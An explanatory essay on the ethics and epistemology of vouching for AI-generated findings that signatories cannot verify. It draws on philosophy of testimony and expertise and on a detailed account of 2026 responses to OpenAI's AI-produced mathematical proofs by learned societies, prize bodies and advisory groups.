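# Vouching for AI findings that the signatory cannot independently verify

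## What does it mean to vouch for a finding?

Vouching for a finding means asserting it to others, inviting them to rely on it, and accepting responsibility if it is wrong. Learned societies do this when they issue scientific statements, as do expert panels when they advise regulators, and engineers and doctors when they sign reports. The signatory is the person or body that vouches for the finding. In the past, a signatory could usually check the finding or knew somebody who could. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce some findings that nobody at the society or on the panel can check, but people may still want someone to vouch for them.

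Checking here means independent verification, which is establishing that a finding is correct without relying on the word of whoever or whatever produced it. A signatory that has not done this is epistemically dependent, meaning that it believes the finding on the strength of another's reasons, which it does not have or could not assess. Patients commonly depend on doctors in this way, and doctors on pharmacologists. It is less common for a body in that position to vouch for the finding to others under its own name.

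Suppose a regulator asks a panel of toxicologists to sign an AI system's one-line finding that a new compound is safe for people at a stated dose. The system reached this finding from a large body of chemical and biological data, and no one on the panel can retrace how.

### Four acts behind one signature

The panel's signature under that line could mean any of the following.

1. Relaying: "The system's output was that the compound is safe." This is false only if the output was something else. A newspaper does the same when it prints a quotation.
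2. Certifying a procedure: "The developers ran the system on the agreed data, and nobody altered the output." This can be perfectly true of a compound that destroys the liver.
3. Endorsing to a stated degree: "Going by the system's past results, we put the chance that the compound is safe at 95%." A graded endorsement is a signed statement of this sort, which says how far, on what grounds and for which parts of a finding the signatory vouches. One toxic compound does not show the figure to be wrong. A long run of them would, because the test is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right: claims made at 95% should come true nineteen times in twenty.
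4. Asserting outright: "The compound is safe." This is false if the compound harms people at that dose.

Different facts would make each of these statements false, so the panel needs to know different things before making each one. To relay the output, it needs only a copy of it, but to assert outright that the compound is safe, it needs some reason to think so. The panel vouches for the finding in full only when it makes the outright assertion. When it relays the output, it vouches for what the output was, and when it issues a certificate, it vouches for how the developers behaved. A reader who sees the panel's name beside the word "safe" may well not notice the difference.

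### Telling as a guarantee

Why asserting a finding demands more of the panel than relaying it depends partly on what an assertion is, and philosophers disagree about that. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion, a speaker who asserts something expresses a belief. If that were all assertion involved, the panel could assert that the compound is safe as soon as its members sincerely thought so.

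On the assurance view of testimony (the philosophical term for any case of learning from someone's say-so), a speaker does more than provide evidence. Richard Moran (2005) argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* that she openly assumes responsibility for the truth of her statement, offering something like a guarantee. This gives her hearer a reason to believe it that differs in kind from ordinary evidence. He thinks this responsibility is left out if we take the natural view of testimony as evidence, where the hearer treats the speaker rather like a thermometer and asks how often she is right.

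In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Edward Hinchman (2005) gives the example of a woman who tells a man that it is noon. Had he merely overheard her telling someone else, he would have been free to believe her or not. But she addressed him and so invited his trust, which gives her grounds to feel slighted if he gives her word no weight at all. In turn, if somebody challenges the man about the time, he is entitled to ask her for a reason, and if she has none she has culpably misled him. Hinchman reserves the word "asserting" for merely putting a claim forward in someone's presence. The panel's outright assertion is telling in his sense, because the panel addresses it to people who will act on it. Hinchman also notes that a speaker can convey a claim indirectly while blocking the hearer from treating it as something she told him. A panel could do this with a relay, by relying on its crest to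 persuade people and disowning the claim afterwards.

The obvious objection is that a guarantee does not make a claim true. Hinchman claims only that telling gives a prima facie entitlement to believe, which other facts can defeat. In his examples, the man may have seen the woman bang her watch against a lamp-post, or she may have got the time from a third person whom he distrusts. He can then decline to believe her without slighting her. A patient who distrusts the AI system could decline the panel's word on the same ground, because the panel's good faith does not make the system more reliable.

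So even a committed assurance theorist needs the source to be reliable. The assurance view adds an account of who owes what to whom, and one can accept that account while doubting that assurance is a special kind of reason to believe. Leo Townsend (2020) does roughly this in *Trust and commitment in collective testimony*. He sets aside when hearers have good reason to believe and looks only at the commitment a speaker makes. On the view he describes, which he extends to groups, the audience gains what Moran calls a "right of complaint" if the claim is false, and may also pass challenges back to the speaker. A doctor whose patient asks how anyone knows the compound is safe can refer the question to the panel. It is much less clear whether the panel can refer it on to the AI system.

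Townsend disagrees with the philosopher Miranda Fricker about what a group commits itself to. Fricker thinks the members jointly commit to being trustworthy on the matter, while Townsend thinks the commitment is primarily to the truth of what the group says. He calls this a change of emphasis, and in most cases it is only that, but it may matter a good deal for a signatory who cannot check the finding. Suppose the compound turns out to be toxic although the panel was honest and careful. The panel could plausibly say that it kept its commitment on Fricker's account, but on Townsend's it did not, and the patients have a complaint, whatever one thinks about taking responsibility without fault.

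### Answerability

Someone is answerable for an assertion if others may properly demand reasons for it and that person must then respond, correct it or withdraw it. The term comes from a debate about moral responsibility. David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) distinguishes three kinds of responsibility, and he gave a later version in *Responsibility from the Margins*. According to Matthew Talbert's review of that book (2016), attributability concerns a person's character, answerability the quality of their judgement, and accountability their regard for others, where a failure invites anger. An answerable person must be able to say why they did something instead of not doing it. The panel must therefore be able to say why it signed when it could have declined or waited for more tests, and citing the system's positive output does not yet explain that.

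Angela Smith (2012), replying to Shoemaker, thinks the only kind of moral responsibility here is answerability. In one example, a husband gives his wife her least favourite flowers every anniversary; in another, he has several affairs. Shoemaker thinks her disappointment at the flowers and her fury at the affairs respond to different kinds of responsibility. Smith replies that the husband is answerable in the same way for both, and that the affairs are simply much worse. Smith's reading seems more natural for signatories, since a published correction and the loss of a licence look like responses to lesser and greater failures of one duty. The disagreement matters little at this stage, though, because both accept that answerability involves openness to a demand for justification. Both are also writing about individual people, so applying the idea to a committee requires an account of group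 commitment like Townsend's.

Smith holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their own evaluation of reasons. Nobody is answerable for their height, because "Why are you so short?" can be answered with an explanation but not a justification. By that test, the panel is answerable for its decision to sign but not for the compound's chemistry. The assurance theorists, however, hold it answerable for the truth of the claim. A comparison with promising, which Hinchman takes from J. L. Austin, suggests how the two views fit together. Someone who promises to deliver a parcel is answerable for making the promise, and the promise also makes them answerable for delivering the parcel.

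Answerability differs from causal responsibility. A faulty freezer that spoils tissue samples may cause a false finding, and an engineer can explain why it failed, but the freezer can't be expected to justify the failure. The panel may have to answer for signing even if it contributed nothing to the error. Answerability also differs from legal liability, which Smith notes may have its own conditions. An insurer can pay for an injury without anyone giving reasons, and a learned society can owe the public an explanation that no court would order.

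Being right also doesn't show that the panel had good reason to sign. It could sign on a coin toss and be right only because the compound happens to be safe. A careful panel can have good reason to sign and still be wrong. On Smith's account, being answerable only opens a person to criticism; whether they deserve any depends on whether they breached a norm.

### Three ways of being unable to check

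A panel might say "We cannot verify this" in three different situations. In the first, a member could have checked the finding in an afternoon, but nobody did. That is negligence, which the panel can fix by checking, and it is not the problem here. In the second, the panel could check, but only at prohibitive cost or delay. For example, the animal studies would take years, and patients need a decision now. In the third, no available expert could check the finding. It might rest on a pattern across so many interacting measurements that no toxicologist could follow it, and no known experiment would settle the question another way.

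The standard term for processes that people cannot follow is epistemic opacity. Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines it relative to a person and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is essentially epistemically opaque to the person if and only if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose computations are too fast and complex for any group of people to reproduce in practice.

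The weaker definition is very easy to satisfy, since a process is opaque to a panel that never opened the file. Essential opacity is closer to the third situation, but the fit is loose because it depends largely on what "impossible" means. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) takes it to mean practical impossibility, which depends on the agent's limited time, money and computing power. On that reading, essential opacity also covers some of the second situation, and a larger budget could make a finding no longer essentially opaque.

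It is also unclear what the "relevant elements" are. In *Opacity thought through*, Claus Beisbart (2021) argues that if a climate simulation is divided into large elements, such as the state of the model at a given moment, scientists can know the outcome of each, so the simulation is not opaque. If it is divided into single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that all of them are relevant. He considers a revised definition by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, under which a computation is opaque if nobody can check its correctness by hand. The idea goes back to arguments over the four-colour theorem, whose proof used a computer to establish a property of more than a thousand configurations. Beisbart prefers to treat opacity as a matter of degree, measured by how difficult it is for humans to know and understand why an outcome arises. For a panel deciding whether to sign,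 the revised definition seems the most useful, since the panel's immediate worry is whether the finding is correct.

Some opacity can be removed. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out that opacity can come merely from restricted access to a model, and that it may exist for some users and not others. If the panel's problem is that the developer keeps the system secret, disclosure would help, but it would not always be enough. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that for neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, even full access to the learning mechanism leaves the learning process opaque.

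People can sometimes verify a finding even when the process that produced it is opaque. If an AI system outputs that 8,633 is 89 times 97, a schoolchild can confirm it without knowing how the system got there. The hard cases are those where the process is opaque and there is no easy way to check the finding directly.

### What the panel could look at instead

Mathematics has an unusual resource for such cases in proof assistants such as Lean, which check every step of a proof written in a formal language. A person or an AI system first has to translate the mathematical statement and its proof into that language, a process called formalisation. The software accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. It rejects a proof with even a single gap, however long the proof is and whether or not any human could read it through. One limit on how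 far to trust the check is that it doesn't establish whether the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended.

Toxicology has no proof checker like Lean. The panel can look at the system's track record, meaning how its earlier findings turned out, such as how many of the last two hundred compounds it rated safe went on to harm someone. It can commission a process audit, which examines how the finding was produced rather than whether it is true, and which might reveal that the developers ran the system ten times and reported the one favourable answer. Or it can make a spot check, directly checking some findings in a batch or some parts of one finding. For instance, it could test the compound on liver cells itself and rely on the system for the heart and kidneys.

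## What have scientific bodies done when handed AI results they could not check?

Mathematicians faced a version of the toxicologists' problem in 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began to release proofs that no person yet fully understood. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes the field's long-standing norm that a paper's authors understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The statement comes from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians whom OpenAI consulted from September onwards. An author's name used to guarantee all three, but during 2026 different people and bodies vouched for different parts, and for many results nobody outside the company vouched for the truth of the theorem.

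### From one disproof to ten theorems

In May, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians backed it with a companion paper. This stayed fairly close to the old norm, since readers could take questions about the mathematics to named human authors.

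OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, presented results on long-standing problems, such as how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions. An internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, found the arguments, using tokens that would have cost a customer roughly $2,000 in total. Staff then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which also formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI declined to list human authors because doing so would misrepresent who had produced the proofs, but it wrote of the manuscripts and the Lean code that "we take responsibility for their correctness".

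That is an outright assertion, and the company explicitly agreed to answer for it. Its weakness is that OpenAI was vouching for its own results. A mathematician who believes the ten results because OpenAI vouches for them has not independently verified anything. Running the Lean files and reading the formal statements would partly verify the results, but OpenAI's signature would then add little reason to believe the theorems.

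### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, meaning its speed grows without bound in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the answer is yes, at least for a fluid with a smooth external force acting on it, one of the versions the official problem allows.

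OpenAI had set an internal model to work on the open Millennium problems a week earlier. The proof came from a group of agents, copies of the model that passed messages to one another, with about 10,000 running at once. They found it about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. The agents sent 2.7 million messages on this problem alone, so no human could have followed the work as it happened. The resulting paper is 166 pages long, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

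OpenAI again signed alone. It said that it was publishing to inform the world about the pace of AI progress, and that it did not intend to claim the prize. Outsiders who believed the result on the first day believed it mainly because of Lean. The formal check gave mathematicians confidence that the proof was correct, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported, though the magazine still wrote of what would follow "if the result holds up to further scrutiny". Scientific American went further and wrote that the check all but guarantees correctness. (A team led from Cambridge later found that the Lean code and the paper do not correspond, though its leader expected the code to stand.)

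### A society, a letter and a prize committee

The European Mathematical Society, the first learned society to respond, had two days to decide what to endorse. Its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the announcement a milestone in the history of mathematics, joined in "admiration and celebration", and said that a major open problem "may finally have been resolved". The society thus vouched for the importance of the event but not for the theorem. It mentioned no check of the proof, by itself or anyone else, and its main worry was that OpenAI kept the model private. However, its hedge was the single word "may", and it also marvelled at how fast the team "arrived at their solution", so a reader in a hurry could easily conclude that Europe's mathematicians had accepted the proof.

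On 11 September, winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), an agency report in The Straits Times, counted 25 signatories. *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica*, published in El Comercio more than a week later, gave 27. More medallists may have signed in between, though neither article says so. The letter followed a public dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused OpenAI of copying an approach that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had developed, and OpenAI denied having had any access to their work.

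The medallists' objection was mostly about what mathematics is for. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes them calling problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They also complained that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work. The signatories could defend these views from their own knowledge, whether or not the Navier–Stokes proof turned out to be correct. The *Leiden Declaration* of June, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, had raised related concerns before the proof existed.

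The Clay Mathematics Institute had the most formal decision to make, and its rules allow it to put that decision off for a long time. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, which its board adopted in revised form in 2018, nobody can submit a solution to it directly. It will consider one only when:

1. a qualifying outlet has published the solution;
2. at least two years have passed since publication;
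3. the global mathematics community has generally accepted it.

The Institute could not have considered the proof before September 2028, even if a qualifying journal had published it on the day of the announcement. In the meantime, it said that the problem had "apparently" been solved and that the proof still needed analysis and verification, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

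Under the rules, the Institute still depends on others, but on a great many people over a long period instead of on one author. This is a sensible precaution when those people read proofs for themselves and discuss the difficult steps. It is less clear how much the Institute could rely on general acceptance if most of the community accepted a proof because Lean had accepted it. The two years would still give critics time to find a misstatement, but the number of people who accepted the proof would no longer indicate how many had checked it.

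### The advisory group

On 21 September OpenAI said that its internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, but did not say which. The company introduced an advisory group, AGMAI, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, where it explained that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians and led to internal discussions about how best to inform the field.

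According to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI approached some of the group's members about an external advisory board, and they decided, with the company's agreement, to create an independent group and invite the others. News reports often describe AGMAI as OpenAI's creation. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group. Its nine members are the Fields medalists Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer, along with Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, Ravi Vakil of Stanford, Ulrike Tillmann of Oxford, Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley, François Charles of the École normale supérieure in Paris and Camillo De Lellis of the Institute. They accept no payment for the work and have no decision-making power at any company, and they say each company is responsible for its own decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds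 that nobody else takes part in their conversations and that, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements, they have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public.

OpenAI described AGMAI's role more broadly than AGMAI did. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*, the company said that AGMAI would review emerging results and help assess their significance, but would not advise on how fast OpenAI should push its internal research. On its own site, AGMAI offers advice on how companies should present and release results and how they should deal with mathematicians generally. Readers told that Gowers, Hairer and Witten "review" a company's theorems will probably assume that the three have checked them. Hairer wrote, in a passage quoted by El Comercio, that the group would be very naive to think that AI labs would not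 try to bend its words to fit their public relations.

AGMAI published its first recommendations on 29 September, after asking mathematicians for their views and receiving over 600 replies. It began by asking the labs to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". The rest of the document is advice for labs that carry on anyway, and it treats two kinds of result separately. If some mathematician fully understands a proof and takes responsibility for it, that person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as mathematicians always have. If nobody understands it, the lab takes on other duties:

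- It should have its models search the literature for related ideas, cite them, and rewrite the proof in the style of a normal paper.
- It should deposit the result in a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls and that records later changes.
- It should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.
- It should formalise the proof as far as possible and state clearly how much it has formalised.
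- It should explain how it chose the problems and, when it releases many results at once, how many others of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve.

The lab should also help pay for the work of understanding the results, and existing non-profit institutions should decide who gets the money. These duties give outsiders something to examine, but none of them requires AGMAI or anyone else to declare a theorem true. The group holds the lab responsible for a proof that nobody understands, and says this responsibility includes making sure that people come to understand it.

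### The 722 manuscripts

A week later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on GitHub, grouped into 372 families. A family may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported from the repository that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. That is about eleven problems for each family published. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so this ratio is not a success rate.

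OpenAI claimed less for these manuscripts than it had in August, when it took responsibility for the correctness of ten results, all with Lean proofs. Now it warned that some of the results it had not formalised could contain problems, and promised to correct them. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) put the formalised share at approximately 42% of the main results (not of the manuscripts), and OpenAI planned to raise it. If each family has one main result, more than 200 main results had no formal proof at that stage. Readers could therefore see that some results had firmer support than others, which is the beginning of a graded endorsement, but OpenAI attached no probability to the unformalised ones.

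On 7 October, a day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI made its first correction by withdrawing three of them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs, according to Techno-Science. The three withdrawals are weak evidence about the overall error rate, because readers had barely started and one mistake accounted for all three. By correcting and withdrawing manuscripts, OpenAI did part of what answerability requires. Answerability also requires giving reasons when asked, which is harder here because, for most of these proofs, the only reasons anyone can give are already in the manuscript.

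AGMAI had advised on this release but stressed that its participation did not validate the results. According to Mediafax, it called publication a first step towards human understanding. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* nevertheless reported that the advisory group had "confirmed" the breakthroughs. International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed the findings, but also that it had described the batch as including solutions to "hundreds" of open questions. Taken literally, that description means that hundreds of proofs are correct. The group presumably meant claimed solutions, and the slip, whether AGMAI's or the newspaper's, shows how easily advice about a release turns into a guarantee of its contents.

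AGMAI also could not have certified that OpenAI had followed its procedure. The company published estimates of the computing power used, statistics on the problems attempted and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families. It left out the prompts, the model's name and the computing time for each problem, all of which matter for testing its account. It also used its own GitHub repository, saying that the repository had protocols for revisions and citations and that the company was still exploring community-hosted alternatives that would meet the group's guidelines. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland of MIT replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

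The sharpest criticism came from the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies. It has 752 members, according to The Indian Express. In a statement on 7 October, AHM (2026) wrote that mathematicians had not asked for this work, and that releasing over 700 files at once was "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". It also accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring AGMAI's central premise, that labs should not test advanced problems on internal models at all.

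This last charge is partly right. OpenAI cited AGMAI's advice to justify releasing results produced by a practice AGMAI had asked it to end. But OpenAI had announced more than 100 of these results a week before AGMAI made that request, and AGMAI's first principle was that labs should release significant results responsibly and as soon as possible. Holding the manuscripts back would have gone against the advice too. AHM's more practical conclusion was that mathematicians should stop working with OpenAI. If they did, OpenAI could no longer gain credibility from their names, but it would also lose some of the people best able to check the results.

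### Yang–Mills

OpenAI handled each subject differently in its next announcement, on 26 October. It simply published the mathematics results. For computer science, it published a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how hard certain problems are for any computer, and asked outside experts, including the scientists who first proposed the hypothesis, to write explanations. It left the release of the physics results to an outside group. The company presented these approaches as experiments and asked for feedback, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. OpenAI would seek no academic credit. The experts would be credited for what they wrote and would make sure that the results acknowledged earlier researchers.

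The physics results included another Millennium problem, on Yang–Mills theory, which supplies the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. The problem asks mathematicians to show that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object, and then that it has a "mass gap", meaning roughly that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the existence part. Its models had produced a proof in ordinary language on 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October. The company said it had waited for the Lean version because the work was so long and complex. Peter Woit of Columbia University quotes the announcement in full on this point in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026).

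David Gross, a Nobel laureate at Santa Barbara, led the outside group at OpenAI's invitation. He recruited Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook, as Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) reported. The committee received a 1,147-page proof and kept it private, saying that before release its members "would like to be convinced that it is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). AGMAI, another expert group dealing with OpenAI, took the opposite view and called for the details to be released to everyone immediately, before anyone vouched for the proof.

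The physicists' order has some merit. A false claim about a famous problem wastes the time of everyone who reads it, and five specialists can spare others that trouble. The physicists later defended themselves on these grounds, saying that OpenAI had approached them with an important claim that they "had neither expected nor solicited". But OpenAI had already announced the claim, and for about two weeks the public had the headline and the names of five eminent physicists but no proof to test.

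On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the members had checked that the Lean formalisation, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. They published the code but not the ordinary-language proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand". Jaffe and Witten had written the essay that sets out the official problem, so the committee included one of the people best placed to judge whether a formal statement matched it. For the proof itself, the members relied on Lean, a qualification that Mint's headline omits. Of all the bodies involved that year, this one came closest to vouching for a finding that its members had not followed, and it was open about its grounds for doing so.

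Woit reports in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee later released the 1,147 pages and conceded that its decision to withhold them had caused "a good deal of controversy". He found that the committee's assessments of the Yang–Mills material mainly compared the Lean code with the claims in ordinary language. Woit says the claim that the material solves half of the Millennium problem is simply untrue. The committee, however, judged that the model had solved the existence part, and Witten, who was not on the committee, called the proof a "very important milestone".

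Woit's criticism is strongest on the rest of the package. OpenAI had advertised "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the established theory of particle physics, but the manuscript's construction lacks the Higgs field that theory needs. Lean cannot check whether a construction deserves that description, and Woit calls the committee's assessments of this part highly incomplete. He is a hostile reader, and says he took only a quick look at the text before judging it very likely worthless. He also notes that no physicist's name is on the manuscript, although he thinks one or more likely helped produce it.

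## When is it reasonable to rely on a human expert one cannot check?

The physicists who vouched for the Yang–Mills proof did not claim to fully understand it. Most scientists likewise believe many things they do not fully understand, including results they use in their own work. Usually, though, they are relying on other people, and philosophers have long argued about when that is reasonable.

### Knowing on someone else's evidence

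Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes a person, A, who has evidence for a claim, and another, B, who has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for it. For example, A might be a cancer researcher who says that laetrile, a supposed remedy, does not cure cancer, and B might have checked only that A is an authority in the field. Hardwig thinks B's belief is rational, even if B could never learn to do the research, could not judge whether A did it well and would not understand A's explanation. Otherwise, a great many beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

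B's reasons are odd, though, because they are about A and not about laetrile. Hardwig denies that they are evidence for the claim, since B's hearing of A's studies does not strengthen the case against laetrile. That seems too strong, because if B is deciding whether to take laetrile, the fact that a competent researcher rejects it ought to count for something. Hardwig admits that the dispute turns on what "evidence" means, and says that most of his argument needs only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's. B may rely on C, who relies on A, but the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence, or everyone in it is passing on a claim that nobody has looked into.

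Experts also depend on others in this way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported an experiment on short-lived "charmed" particles. According to William Bugg, one of the authors, making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups in different places then analysed the data, measuring 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that involved charm. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results required it.

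Hardwig offers two possible answers to whether anyone knows what that experiment found. Either a person can know something vicariously, without having the evidence or perhaps even fully understanding the claim, or only the community knows it, so that a physicist on the team may say "we know" but not "I know". Anyone who rejects both has to accept that much of modern science is not knowledge, which he thinks would take some courage. The "we know" answer suits a collaboration that signs its own paper, but it is less helpful to a toxicology panel vouching for somebody else's finding, because the panel's "we" does not include the people who have the evidence.

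Both answers require B to trust that A is honest as well as competent, because B cannot test A's work. Hardwig therefore says a layperson may reject an expert's view because the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues, but not because the layperson finds the argument weak. A sequel, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), describes such trust as "at least partially blind" (quoted in Goldman 2001, *Experts*).

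### Choosing between two experts

Goldman doubts that the trust has to be blind. He asks how a novice could reasonably prefer one expert to another, and suggests five kinds of evidence. Suppose a regulator with no training in toxicology hears two toxicologists disagree about whether a compound is safe. She could consider:

1. Their arguments. She would need to know toxicology to judge most of the premises. Without it, she can still notice that one of them has a reply to every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman takes this as an indirect sign of expertise, but warns that a well-coached witness can give the same impression.
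2. The agreement of other experts. Counting them takes no knowledge of the subject. Finding out whether they reached their views separately may take some.
3. Credentials, and what other experts think of these two. Anyone can read a CV, but the regulator is then relying on the toxicology of whoever awarded the degrees.
4. Interests and biases. Outsiders can often discover these. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to spot.
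5. Track record. The regulator has to recognise a right answer once it arrives, but she does not have to be able to work it out beforehand.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five sources of evidence. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only a specialist can say today whether the prediction is true, but anyone will be able to tell on the day. Someone who repeatedly gets such things right, when many wrong answers were possible, probably has some special knowledge. The method works for predictions about eclipses, car repairs and, eventually, the toxicity of compounds. It works less well for pure mathematics, because laypeople will never be able to see that many theorems are true. A novice judging a mathematician's record would mostly be finding out what other mathematicians had accepted.

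### When a second expert adds nothing

Agreement among experts seems the easiest of these kinds of evidence to collect, and a statement signed by a whole panel may contain little other evidence. How strong this evidence is depends on why the experts agree.

Goldman works this out with likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of getting it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

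In a made-up example, the regulator initially thinks the compound is as likely to be safe as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. Dr Rossi calls 90% of safe compounds safe, but also 30% of unsafe ones. When she calls this compound safe, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. The odds that it is safe become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

Then Dr Lund also says the compound is safe. The odds that it is safe rise again, multiplied by the probability that Lund would agree with Rossi's "safe" if the compound were safe, divided by the probability that she would agree if it were unsafe.

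| How Lund reaches her view | Agrees if safe | Agrees if unsafe | Further ratio | Probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs her own tests, as good as Rossi's | 90% | 30% | 3 | 90% |
| Reads Rossi's report critically | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 82% |
| Goes along with Rossi four times in five, whatever the truth | 80% | 80% | 1 | 75% |
| Always repeats Rossi's view | 100% | 100% | 1 | 75% |

If Lund agrees with Rossi four times in five whatever the truth, she is what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector. Neither her agreement nor her disagreement adds any evidence. If she always repeats Rossi's view, she is as accurate as Rossi, so her track record could look excellent. A hundred colleagues like that would leave the probability at 75%, whereas agreement among four independent experts of Rossi's quality, including Rossi, would raise it to nearly 99%.

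So the regulator needs some reason to think that Lund might have noticed if Rossi was wrong. Lund could have run separate experiments or checked Rossi's reasoning for flaws. Goldman thinks novices can often presume that scientists criticise one another enough to be partly independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that novices could presume full independence unless they had evidence against it. Goldman doesn't go that far, because people in one field so often take their views from the same third person. This seems right. If twelve members of a panel sign because they all trust the chair, their signatures give readers no more evidence than the chair's opinion alone.

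### The classification of finite simple groups

Mathematicians relied on one another on an unusually large scale when they classified the finite simple groups. A group is a set of elements with an operation for combining them that obeys a few rules. For example, the rotations of a square form a group, since doing one rotation after another gives another rotation. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as the primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of three kinds or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

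Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, quote an estimate that the proof fills 10,000 to 15,000 pages, in some 500 articles by more than 100 mathematicians. Steingart (2012), in *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, gives 300 to 500 articles and 5,000 to 10,000 pages. The estimates differ partly because it was never quite clear which papers belonged to the proof. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2023), in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, argue that any good account of the theorem's standing must be social, since no individual has read the whole proof.

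Reviewers could not always follow even the individual papers. Paul Fong, who reviewed a 260-page paper from 1970 by his former teacher Richard Brauer and two others, admitted that he had "neither read nor followed all of the details". Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated the project from the early 1970s, had trouble following a paper by John Walter. "I said I couldn't. Neither could the referee," he told an interviewer. The community relied partly on the authors' reputations instead.

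Gorenstein announced that the proof was complete as of February 1981, but it had a large gap. One major case, the "quasithin" groups, had only a partial, unpublished treatment, which was faulty. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a work of about 1,000 pages. In the meantime, specialists went on vouching for the theorem. Walter Feit wrote in 1983 that most experts thought the proof "essentially correct" and expected any errors to be minor and to add no new group to the list. The quasithin gap was not minor, but as far as anyone knows, the list is complete.

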